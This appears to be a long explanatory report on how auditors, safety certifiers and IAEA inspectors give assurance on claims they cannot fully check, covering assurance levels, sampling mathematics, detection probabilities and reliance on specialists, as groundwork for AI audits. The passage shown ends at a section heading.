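# How auditors, safety certifiers and nuclear inspectors handle claims they cannot fully check, and what follows for AI audits

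## What does an auditor promise when not everything can be checked?

An audit is an independent examination of a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. The most familiar kind is the financial audit. A supermarket chain may record several hundred million sales in a year, as well as wages, rents, loans and payments to suppliers. Its managers summarize these in a set of accounts, and an accountant from an outside firm signs a report stating that the accounts give a fair picture. Investors and banks rely on this report, although the accountant's team has looked at only a small part of the transactions.

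Safety certifiers and nuclear inspectors are in much the same position. An aviation regulator approves an airliner without having seen how it handles every possible fault. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report on whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, although they have not searched the whole country. In this report, a *verifier* is anyone who checks another party's claim for the benefit of outsiders, which includes auditors, certifiers and inspectors. The *auditee* is the company, manufacturer or state whose claims the verifier checks. *Assurance* is the justified confidence the verifier gives people who did not check for themselves.

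People who want outsiders to audit AI companies have recently taken an interest in the methods of financial auditors, safety certifiers and nuclear inspectors. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called the financial system "an obvious referent for AI assurance". Whether these methods carry over to AI depends on what the verifiers who use them promise, which is less than most people suppose.

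### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, gives the most general description of this work in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). In its account, every engagement has at least three parties: the auditee, the verifier and the users of the report. The auditee may be one of the users but not the only one, and the verifier may be neither the auditee nor a user. The auditee may still hire the verifier, as companies normally do with their auditors, which raises the worry that the verifier's judgement will come to serve the client.

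The auditor also needs a claim to check. In a financial audit, as the NTIA points out, managers make and certify the claim first, and the auditor then reviews it. Claims can also concern things other than money, such as a factory's capacity, a company's compliance with a law, or how well its internal controls work, meaning the routines it uses to prevent and catch its own mistakes.

A claim is true or false only against some benchmark, and auditors call these benchmarks criteria. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. The same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other. So the IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, and reliable enough that different verifiers would reach much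 the same result. Users must also be able to find out what the criteria were. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so a bare statement that a product is "safe" would fail this requirement, however much evidence the manufacturer had collected.

The IAASB offers rules of thumb for ranking evidence but warns that they have exceptions. Evidence from outside the auditee is more reliable than evidence from within. Watching a control operate is better than asking whether it operates, and a record written at the time is better than a later recollection. Collecting more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. Even good evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive, and the verifier has to decide when there is enough to sign a written report.

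### Reasonable and limited assurance

How much a verifier must check depends on which of two levels of assurance it has promised. *Reasonable assurance*, the level given in a full financial audit, requires the verifier to reduce the risk of clearing a seriously false claim to an acceptably low level. The basic standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, describes this assurance as high but not absolute (*AS 1000*, 2024). Neither the PCAOB nor the IAASB attaches a percentage to it, and the IAASB treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

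For *limited assurance*, the verifier does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. In the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the board's staff drafted specimen reports at both levels on an imaginary company's climate and other sustainability disclosures. A verifier giving reasonable assurance writes that, in the verifier's opinion, the disclosures are "fairly presented, in all material respects". A verifier giving limited assurance writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" otherwise, and warns that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

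The negative wording is easy to misread because a verifier who had barely looked could write it truthfully. Its value depends on how thoroughly the verifier checked. The IAASB requires work that is likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and limited assurance can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, which is why the specimen limited assurance report includes a section summarising what the verifier did and the reasonable assurance one does not.

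The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) calls reasonable assurance on historical accounts an audit and limited assurance a review. Investors in US companies see reviews in quarterly accounts, where the auditor reports, in the PCAOB's wording, that it is "not aware of any material modifications" that the figures need.

Limited assurance is not an option for claims that nobody can check properly. The IAASB holds that if a claim or its criteria are unsuitable for one level of assurance, they are unsuitable for the other. A verifier who set out to give reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance because they could not find the evidence.

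Both wordings contain the phrase "in all material respects". An error is *material* if, alone or together with other errors, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. If a supermarket chain misrecords one delivery of tinned tomatoes, the error is immaterial because no investor would act differently on learning of it. Materiality depends on what users need, so the IAASB keeps the threshold the same at both levels of assurance. A verifier giving limited assurance looks for errors of the same size as a full auditor does, but is more likely to miss them.

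The intent behind a misstatement can matter as well as its size. In a 2022 statement, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the accounting staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned auditors not to assume that a small misstatement is immaterial if it was deliberate. A small lie may be reason enough to doubt larger figures from the same managers.

### Audits, certificates and inspections

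People use "audit", "certification" and "inspection" loosely, and the three overlap in practice. The standards body BSI lists testing, inspection and certification as separate functions within conformity assessment, which is the process of establishing whether something meets its requirements. The maker, the buyer or an independent third party may carry them out.

An inspector examines a particular thing or place and reports what is there on the day. A certifier decides whether a product, system or person meets a fixed set of requirements, and the decision usually grants permission, such as allowing a manufacturer to sell an aircraft. An auditor gives an opinion on someone else's account of events, normally over a period that has ended. When an auditor reports on how well a company's procedures worked, the conclusion ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the IAASB says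 explicitly that it does not extend to whether the procedures will keep working. An aircraft certifier, by contrast, has to vouch for future flights, which is harder to do on the same kind of evidence.

### Five reasons why a claim cannot be fully checked

The most obvious reason auditors can't check everything is volume. Nobody can re-examine several hundred million supermarket sales, so the auditor tests a sample. The next section covers how a sample can support conclusions about the rest.

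Sometimes a verifier could examine everything and still not know whether a claim is true. A company that owes pensions to former staff must state how large that debt is today, which depends on how long those people will live, so the auditor needs an actuary. Under the IAASB's framework, the auditor may accept an expert's findings as evidence after concluding that the expert's work is adequate, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. It is hard to judge the adequacy of work one could not have done oneself, and a separate section covers how auditors handle claims outside their own expertise.

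Other claims concern events that have not happened. The IAASB's imaginary company has published a plan for becoming a low-carbon business, and the plan rests partly on hypothetical assumptions about future events and management's actions. A verifier can check whether the company has disclosed those assumptions and whether its figures follow from them, but cannot yet check whether the plan will come true. Claims about very rare events pose a similar problem. If a fault should not occur even once in the working life of an entire fleet of aircraft, no affordable test programme will run long enough to confirm that it won't, so certifiers have had to judge something else.

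Restricted access is a different problem, because the evidence exists but the verifier cannot get it. For example, a company might refuse to let its auditor write to a customer to confirm a debt. If a restriction keeps the verifier from evidence needed to bring the risk down to the appropriate level, the IAASB does not allow a clean report at either level of assurance. The verifier has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or in some cases consider resigning. That rule gives a financial auditor some leverage, since the company wants the clean report. Outside auditors of AI companies also have to settle what they may see, and a later section covers what they can check today.

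Last, the auditee may be hiding something. Two employees who work together can forge both an order and the matching delivery note, and an auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Concealment makes each of the other difficulties worse, because someone has made the items that most need attention look ordinary. The section on nuclear inspectors explains the system they have had to build around this possibility.

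Two later sections cover the failures of Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the Boeing 737 MAX. They lead to the questions of who should choose and pay the verifier and who checks the auditors. The remaining sections return to AI and cover the new audit laws and company pledges, the older methods that work for AI audits, and the questions the evidence leaves open.

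### The expectation gap

Many people take a clean audit report to mean that the accounts are correct and the company is honest. Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what the standards commit the auditor to, and this gap is widest over fraud.

The auditor's job includes looking for fraud, within limits. The IAASB's revised standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement due to fraud. Frauds too small to be material fall outside this duty, and the auditor does not decide whether anyone has broken the law. Managers and the directors who oversee them are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The IAASB also accepts an "unavoidable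 risk" that a properly planned and performed audit will miss some material misstatements. That risk is greater when managers commit the fraud, since they can manipulate the records or override the controls that would catch an employee doing the same.

So an auditor can miss a large fraud and still have kept the promise. Investors who have lost money find this hard to accept, and they have some reason to be suspicious, because an auditor who missed the same fraud through idleness can offer the same explanation. The two cases look alike until someone examines the working papers. The SEC's staff reported that when US inspectors examined them, they consistently found auditors who had applied too little scepticism or had responded inadequately to warning signs of fraud. The gap between what the public expects and what auditors deliver therefore exists partly because the public expects too much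 and partly because some auditors do less than their own standards require.

The SEC's staff had also heard that auditors often begin a discussion of fraud by listing what they are not obliged to do. They called this "deeply concerning" because it could weaken the scepticism needed to detect fraud. The IAASB has since moved in the same direction. According to its fact sheet on the revised standard (2025), the board put the auditor's duties at the front of the text, ahead of management's, and separated them from the passage on the limits of an audit. It also made clear that those limits do not excuse an auditor who settles for weak evidence. The revision applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company with a December year-end, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts.

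None of this removes the unavoidable risk, and regulators and standard-setters still disagree about how suspicious an auditor should be at the outset. Under the IAASB's 2013 framework, a verifier may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. Verifiers need not disregard past experience of a client's honesty, but they must stay sceptical. The PCAOB asks auditors to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty. The SEC's staff go further and say that even a "trust but verify" approach may create bias if it starts from a belief that the managers are honest. More suspicious audits cost more, and an auditor who tried to authenticate every invoice would again have too many items to check.

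### Do audits check, or only reassure?

The accounting scholar Michael Power drew a harsher conclusion in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999, first published in 1997). He argued that auditing had spread because politicians and the public demanded accountability, and that these demands "live uneasily with their operational capabilities", meaning that people wanted more from audits than auditors knew how to supply.

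Performance is often hard to check, but a company's system for controlling its performance leaves records that an auditor can inspect. Auditors therefore generally examine the system, and organisations learn to produce the records that auditors look for. The resulting clean report comforts everyone, but it is now only weakly linked to the performance people cared about. The organisation may even be worse off, because it now spends its effort on being auditable. On this view, better explanation would not close the expectation gap, because the purpose of the audit is to provide comfort.

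Partial checking is still useful. A bookkeeper who does not know which invoices the auditor will check has a reason not to forge any, and the IAASB's revised standard strengthens the requirement that auditors build unpredictability into their procedures. Checking also uncovers some frauds and many honest errors. But it deters little fraud unless the auditee believes that a damaging finding would change the auditor's report.

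Another objection concerns Power's evidence. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discussed the criticism that the book had tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they showed the effect in question. Cases chosen this way can prove that audits sometimes become hollow, but not how often.

Defenders of auditing also have trouble measuring how well it works. The NTIA judged that the American system of accounting and auditing standards has proven "relatively effective", while acknowledging its critics, but put no figure on the effect. The statistics omit frauds that audits deterred, as well as frauds that every auditor missed and that have not yet collapsed. The number of scandals is therefore weak evidence for or against auditing. It is more useful to ask how likely a verifier using each method is to find a serious error, if there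 is one.

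## How can a sample vouch for what nobody examined?

A verifier who picks items at random can calculate the *detection probability*, the chance that the planned checks would find a violation of a stated size if one existed. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors both plan samples this way, with similar formulas, but auditors usually plan for honest mistakes, whereas inspectors plan for a state that knows their methods and wants to defeat them.

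### Why 59 clean invoices can be enough

Suppose the supermarket chain paid a million supplier invoices last year, and company rules required a manager to approve each one. The auditor wants to know how often staff paid without approval. If they did so for 5% of invoices, a randomly drawn invoice has a 95% chance of having been approved. The chance that two were both approved is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that all were approved shrinks with each draw and falls just below 5% at the 59th. An auditor who draws 59 invoices at random and finds that all were approved can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

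The general formula for a sample without errors is:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

With 95% confidence and a 5% error rate, this gives 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, contains almost the same figure. An auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more errors in the 60, they may conclude that the risk is too high. With one error in the sample, the auditor needs 93 items to reach 95% confidence.

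"95% confidence" means that if the true error rate were 5%, at most one sample in twenty would contain no errors. The probability that the chain's error rate is below 5% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before sampling, so it need not be 95%.

The formula doesn't use the total number of invoices, because each draw's chance of hitting a bad one depends on the share that are bad. A sample of 59 would therefore be enough for ten million invoices as well as for one million. The PCAOB notes that the number of items has virtually no effect on sample size unless that number is very small. For low error rates, the required sample size is roughly three divided by the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) applies it to software that narrows a large collection to a shortlist.

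### How weak controls enlarge the sample

Auditors do not always need 95% confidence from a sample, because they have other evidence too. They weigh it with the audit risk model, whose parts the PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines. *Inherent risk* is the chance that a material misstatement arises in the first place. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent it or catch it in time, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. *Audit risk* is the chance that the misstatement gets past everyone:

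audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% on the chain's supplier invoices and, to be cautious, sets inherent risk at 100%. After testing the controls, the auditor judges that the controls would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time. The auditor also compares each shop's purchases with its sales, and expects this comparison to miss half of the misstatements that the controls miss. The sample's own risk of missing a material misstatement can then be as high as 5% / (100% × 30% × 50%), or 33%. If the tolerable error rate is 5%, a sample of 22 invoices with no errors is enough.

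Suppose the auditor discovers that in many shops one person orders the goods, confirms the delivery and approves the payment. The auditor can no longer rely on the controls, so control risk rises to 100% and the sample may carry a risk of only 10%, which requires 45 invoices. If comparing purchases with sales also proves useless, the permitted risk falls to 5% and the sample grows to 59.

The PCAOB calls these percentages subjective assessments and warns that the model leaves out some factors. An auditor short of time could shrink the sample by giving the controls a better rating, which is one reason the PCAOB expects evidence from tests of the controls before an auditor relies on them.

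Multiplying the risks can also mislead when one person can make several checks fail. Each risk should be the chance of missing a misstatement that has already got past the earlier checks. A finance director who can override the controls can probably also forge the documents the auditor will examine, so a fraud that has got past the controls is more likely than an ordinary error to get past the sample. An auditor who estimates the sample's risk from ordinary errors will underestimate the risk of missing such a fraud.

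An audit risk of 5% can leave more than 5% of cleared accounts wrong, even when the percentages behind it are accurate. If half of 100 accounts reach the auditor with a material misstatement and the tests miss a tenth of those, audit risk is 5%. The auditor catches 45 bad accounts and clears the other 5 along with the 50 good ones, so one in eleven cleared accounts is wrong.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

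When an auditor picks invoices at random, a $50 invoice has the same chance of selection as a $500,000 one. That makes sense for counting missing approvals, but not for finding errors that add up to a large sum. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor instead treats every recorded dollar as a separate item with an equal chance of selection.

Suppose the chain also supplies restaurants, and its books show that they owe it $100 million. The auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $5 million. If that much of the debt is fictitious, 5% of the dollars are bad, and the earlier calculation gives 59 selections, or 60 by the rule of three. The auditor lists the debts, picks a random starting point and takes every 1,666,667th dollar. For each selected dollar, the auditor checks the whole debt it belongs to, for instance by writing to the restaurant. A debt of $2 million is certain to be selected, while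 one of $500,000 has a 30% chance and one of $5,000 has a 0.3% chance.

Correcting the errors found in a sample is not enough, because the unexamined items probably contain more. The PCAOB requires auditors to project the errors they find onto all the items. In its example, an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement projects $60,000. The auditor then compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the true misstatement. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000 on a balance of $1 million, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring, but one close to $50,000 leaves too little margin.

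Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstated debts but often misses understated ones. If a clerk enters a $2 million debt as $2,000, the chance that the sample includes it drops from 100% to about one in 800.

### How many items must a nuclear inspector check?

Nuclear inspectors start from a *significant quantity* of material, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg.

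Take a store that holds 200 items, each with 2 kg of plutonium according to the operator's records. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least four items and leave dummies in their place. If inspectors pick n of the N items at random, each dummy has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping selection, and all d dummies escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

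n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The inspectors need to check 32 of the 200 items for a 50% chance of detection, and 88 for a 90% chance. The formula is approximate because it ignores the fact that once one dummy falls outside the sample, the next is slightly less likely to. It can therefore make the sample slightly too large, but never too small. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, showed that the exact calculation never saves more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards. Here it saves one item at the 90% level and none at 50%.

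Unlike the auditor's sample, this one grows with the population. In a store of 2,000 such items, a 50% chance of finding at least one of four dummies takes 319 checks. This is because the auditor tolerates a fixed *share* of errors, while the inspector is looking for a fixed *number* of falsified items, however large the store. The inspector needs fewer checks when the diverter has to falsify more items. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power station with 100 assemblies, or bundles, of low-enriched uranium fuel. A diverter would need 15 of them for a significant quantity, so five checks give a 50% chance of detection.

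The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, and Geist's course lists 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A single visit with a 50% chance of missing a bomb's worth of material would give poor assurance, but inspections are also meant to deter, and a government may not want to risk its international standing on a 50% chance of being caught. Repeat visits also improve the odds. If the dummies stay where they are and inspectors draw a fresh sample each time, two visits at 50% give a 75% chance of detection.

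### Why inspectors need several instruments

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who selects a dummy will recognise it. In practice, whether an inspector recognises a falsified item depends on how much of its material is missing. The IAEA calls the falsification a *gross defect* when all or most of the item's material is missing, a *partial defect* when some fraction remains, and a *bias defect* when only a small fraction is missing.

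A quick radiation check exposes a gross defect by showing whether an item contains any nuclear material. To find a partial defect, the inspector has to measure the amount, with a precision of about 10% according to Geist's course. Finding a bias defect requires laboratory analysis of a small sample, accurate to better than 1%. Inspectors can take such a sample from a drum of powder but not from a sealed fuel assembly. They therefore divide their checks among the methods and try to make as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

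In *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) showed how a diverter could exploit the gaps between instruments' detection thresholds. Their hypothetical cooling pond held 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. The inspectors made 25 measurements with a scanner that detects a single missing pin, 65 with a device that detects when about 30% of the pins are gone, and 10 with a device that detects only an empty assembly. The diverter's best strategy was to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just under the 30% threshold. Only the 25 scans could then detect the theft, with a 13% chance of success. Emptying four assemblies would have raised that chance to about 15%, and taking one pin from each of 384 assemblies would have raised it to about 98%.

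Simulations like this one draw items at random from an imaginary store, imitate the measurements and repeat the inspection thousands of times. Researchers have used them to test the assumptions behind the IAEA's planning, one of which is that the diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. Joyce and colleagues tried an uneven pattern, with 4 pins missing from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another 10, against a plan designed for a 50% chance of detection. The chance rose to about 91% because the pattern exposed 31 falsified assemblies to the scanner, compared with 14 in the diverter's best even pattern. This was only one example, and another uneven pattern might work better for the diverter. Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021) tested the same assumption more widely in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* and reported "significant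 complexity" in how well partial-defect measurements perform.

The IAEA's planners also assume that all items in a group contain the same amount of material. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) calls this assumption "generally invalid to some extent". If three of the 200 items in the earlier store held 2.7 kg each, a diverter could empty just those three, and the 32 checks would have a 41% chance of detecting the diversion instead of 50%.

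Inspectors also usually plan separately for each group of similar items, although a diverter can take a little from several groups. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues calculated that a diverter at an imaginary enrichment plant with three groups of uranium cylinders would do best to take a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. Inspectors would then have an 11.2% chance of noticing. A plan that looks adequate for each group can therefore be weaker for the whole plant.

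### Estimating mistakes or outwitting an opponent

An auditor who finds errors in 2% of a sample takes 2% as the best estimate for all the items. This works if the errors are careless, because a tired clerk does not choose which invoices to get wrong. As Bevill and colleagues explain, IAEA planners calculate the detection probability for many ways of removing a significant quantity of nuclear material. They report the lowest probability, rather than estimating how much a state typically diverts, because they assume the diverter has made the same calculation and chosen the method least likely to be detected.

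Financial fraud is deliberate, like the diversion of nuclear material, and the SEC's staff have warned auditors not to focus on the risk of error and overlook the risk of fraud. Monetary-unit sampling gives some protection against fraud, although auditors rarely describe it that way. If a manager invents $5 million of debt, a sample of about 60 dollars has a 95% chance of including some of it, whether the manager splits it into three large debts or a thousand small ones. If the auditor sampled invoices instead, a manager who put the whole sum into three of them would probably escape detection. But selecting a false debt exposes the fraud only if the auditor recognises that it is false, and the manager may have arranged for someone to confirm the debt.

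All these probabilities hold only if the auditee doesn't know which items the verifier will choose. If an auditor always examines debts above $1 million and visits the same five warehouses, a manager can keep false entries below that amount or assign them to other warehouses. In tests of account balances, the PCAOB permits "haphazard" selection, where the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern, but a long-serving bookkeeper may notice habits that the auditor is unaware of. Choosing items with a random number generator avoids this problem.

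The auditee also must not be able to repair or hide a selected item before the verifier sees it. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as one concealment method. A week's warning makes this easier, and the standard safeguards agreement requires at least that much notice for routine inspections at many sites. The minimum is 24 hours at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice. At some plants the operator also sends regular records of its activities to a secure electronic mailbox, so an inspector who arrives at short notice can compare the plant with what the operator declared before knowing about the visit.

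Inspectors looking for misuse of a plant, rather than missing items, sample dates. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) modelled the chance that a random visit would happen while signs of misuse were still visible. Even a thorough annual visit on a fixed date could miss misuse every time if the operator always cleaned up beforehand.

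A company could also improve its audit results by deliberately losing the documents for an item that would count against it. The PCAOB guards against this in tests of controls by telling auditors that they should ordinarily count a selected item as an error if they cannot examine it in any suitable way.

### Items that are not on the list

A sample cannot reveal items missing from the records it is drawn from. If the chain has left $10 million of unpaid bills out of its books, no sample of recorded bills will include them, however large. This is the *completeness problem*, and the remedy is to sample from another source where the missing items would appear. The PCAOB suggests looking at payments made after year-end, since a supplier with an unrecorded bill will still expect payment. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from the shipping documents and look for the matching entries.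 *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* similarly concludes that sampling the items rejected by shortlisting software is a more efficient way to find relevant items it missed than sampling the whole collection.

An auditor can find an omitted item only if it left a trace somewhere the auditor knows to look. If a company has agreed to pay a bill through a subsidiary the auditor doesn't know about, the company's own records may contain no trace of it. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with undeclared sites, which no sample of declared material can reveal.

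A sample will probably miss rare items even when they are on the list. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a verifier who checks each item with a probability of 10% will select at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. Raising the sample size helps slowly. According to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the error rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean items, and 0.6% after 500. To rule out an error rate of one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean items. A supermarket chain can tolerate one wrong invoice in a million, but safety certifiers often have to rule out much rarer failures, which they cannot do by sampling.

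### Does software make sampling unnecessary?

Audit software can now read every transaction in a company's records. It can match each invoice with an order and a delivery note, flag payments made at midnight and list suppliers that share a bank account with an employee. Reading every transaction removes the risk that a sample will miss the bad items and makes a single odd payment among millions much easier to find.

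The remaining risk comes from the check itself. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American accountants' institute, says that a representative sample should give the same result, at the stated risk, as examining every item "in the same way". A check that cannot recognise a forgery will therefore miss it even when applied to every item. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor may test all the transactions and still fail to detect a material misstatement. Forged orders with matching delivery notes get past software as easily as past a human auditor. To discover that the goods never arrived, someone has to go to the warehouse or ask the supplier, and nobody can do that for a million transactions.

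Reading every record doesn't solve the completeness problem either, since the software reads only what the company has recorded. The software also produces false alarms. If a rule wrongly flags one transaction in a thousand, 300 million sales will produce 300,000 false alerts. The auditor cannot investigate them all, so has to choose which to examine, either by judgement or by sampling.

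## What do auditors do with claims outside their own expertise?

After choosing a sample of debts, bank balances or pension obligations, the auditor has to find out whether each figure is right. Auditors often cannot check a figure directly, because the money is in someone else's bank or the amount depends on how long former staff will live, so they turn to people who know more. Ranked from strongest evidence to weakest, these sources are banks and other outside parties, specialists the auditor hires, specialists the company hires, and the company's own managers, who give written assurances.

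This order has exceptions, as does the IAASB's ranking of evidence. For example, a bank employee who takes bribes is a less reliable source than an honest actuary on the company's payroll.

### Asking an outside party

A *confirmation* is a third party's direct reply to a question from the auditor, such as a restaurant's answer about what it owes the supermarket chain. Since 1939, US auditors have normally had to write to a company's customers to confirm their debts. The PCAOB (2023), in the release that introduced its current confirmation standard, AS 2310, traces this rule to a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The company had invented stock and customer debts, and its auditors missed this because they had not written to the customers.

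Under AS 2310, the auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. Company staff must not take part, because anyone who handles the requests can redirect them to an accomplice. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who let company staff send requests or collect replies. A request that asks for an answer only if the figure is wrong is not enough by itself, because a customer who doesn't reply may have agreed with the figure or thrown the request away. The international standard, ISA 505, also requires auditors to keep control of the process, but international standards largely let the auditor decide when a confirmation is necessary.

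Even with a genuine reply, the auditor has to assume that the person replying knows the answer and has no reason to lie. The reply also covers only part of the claim, since a restaurant can truthfully confirm a debt that it will never be able to pay. Replies have also become harder to get. Many companies now tell customers not to answer unexpected letters about their accounts, in case they come from fraudsters. Many banks answer auditors only through an electronic intermediary, which the auditor must then rely on too.

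### Specialists who work for the auditor

Auditors can't confirm the size of a pension debt by writing to an outside party, because no outside party knows it. For claims like this, they use a *specialist*, an expert in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as an actuary or appraiser. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a staff paper, distinguishes three roles. A *company specialist* helps prepare the figures in the accounts. An *auditor-employed specialist* works for the audit firm and helps check those figures, and an *auditor-engaged specialist* does the same as an outside contractor.

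Specialists employed by the auditor must be as independent of the company as the rest of the audit team. The auditor assesses an outside contractor's objectivity as a matter of degree, and may use a contractor with ties to the company after doing extra work to check the results. In both cases, the auditor and specialist agree beforehand who will test the data, assumptions and methods. The auditor then reviews the specialist's work, more closely if the figure is important or risky or the specialist is less able. The international standard, ISA 620, covers employees and contractors together and has similar requirements.

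An auditor who relies on a specialist is still responsible for the conclusion. But the PCAOB's staff concede that a specialist's work "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor", who may not have full access to it or know enough to follow it. An auditor can ask an actuary why they expect pensioners to live to 86 on average and judge whether the answer sounds sensible, but would probably not notice a subtle mistake in the mortality model.

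### Specialists who work for the company

When a company's own actuary has calculated its pension debt, the auditor first assesses whether the actuary is qualified and whether the company can influence the result. The auditor then examines the calculation. Data from the company, such as the list of former staff and their ages, must be accurate and complete, and data from elsewhere must be relevant and reliable. The important assumptions, including any that managers supplied, must be reasonable. The methods must suit the circumstances and the accounting rules.

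The auditor doesn't have to repeat the actuary's calculation or judge whether it meets every technical standard of the profession. How much the auditor should check depends partly on the expert's competence and objectivity. In an example from the PCAOB's staff, an oil company's reserve engineer reports to the finance chief and earns more when profits rise, so the engineer's estimate needs much more checking than one from an actuary at a respected firm with many clients. The international rules on a company's experts, in ISA 500, are similar.

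The staff paper also lists mistakes that PCAOB inspectors have seen, but does not give their frequency. Some auditors put the company specialist's report in the file and did nothing further to evaluate it. Others overlooked published information that contradicted the report or their own risk assessment. Some identified a risky estimate but failed to test it properly. Others lacked the skills for the work and still did not bring in a specialist. Some checked the financial data behind an estimate but not the other data, such as the geological data behind an oil reserve or the employee records behind a pension calculation. Comparing a list of employees with personnel files takes no actuarial training, so these auditors skipped work they were able to do.

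### The company's own word

At the end of an audit, senior managers sign a letter of *written representations* to the auditor. In it they state, for example, that they have handed over all the relevant records and told the auditor about any fraud they know of. Both the US standard, AS 2805, and the international one, ISA 580, require this letter, but the auditor cannot use it as a substitute for other evidence. If managers refuse to confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, the auditor cannot give a clean report.

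The letter helps mainly because it makes managers commit themselves. A finance director who has kept quiet about a side agreement must now either disclose it or sign a false statement. A dishonest manager will sign anyway, yet on some matters the auditor has little other evidence. If the supermarket chain says it intends to keep a loss-making warehouse open, the auditor can read board minutes and budgets and check whether the chain carried out earlier plans, but only the managers know what they intend.

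### Valuing something that nobody trades

Most large estimates mix facts that the auditor can check with assumptions that nobody can. Suppose the supermarket chain holds a stake in a private delivery company and has to report its *fair value*, the price it would fetch in an orderly sale today. Nobody trades the shares, so there is no market price to look up. The chain expects the stake to bring in $8 million next year and 2% more each year after that. It assumes that a buyer would want a return of 10% a year, known as the discount rate. The value is then:

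$8 million / (10% − 2%) = $100 million

| Input | What the auditor can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million received last year | Bank statements | Whether last year was typical |
| $8 million expected next year | Signed contracts; accuracy of past forecasts | Whether the company will win the new customers it expects |
| 2% growth | Forecasts for the industry | Whether the company will keep pace with its industry |
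| 10% discount rate | Interest rates; returns on listed delivery companies | Which companies are comparable, and how much extra return the risk deserves |

US and international standards let the auditor test such an estimate by examining how the company arrived at it, making an independent estimate, or looking at what happened after year-end. If the chain sells the stake in February, the sale price is better evidence than any model, but usually there is no sale.

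A valuation specialist might consider any discount rate between 9% and 11% reasonable. The stake is worth $114 million at 9% and $89 million at 11%. If the auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $5 million, this $25 million range is five times that amount. Managers who want a higher profit can choose 9%, and no specialist will be able to call them wrong. The auditor can check whether the company's other estimates all lean the same way, which would suggest bias. Enron reported profits from estimates of this kind, as a later section explains.

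### Who does the work and who decides?

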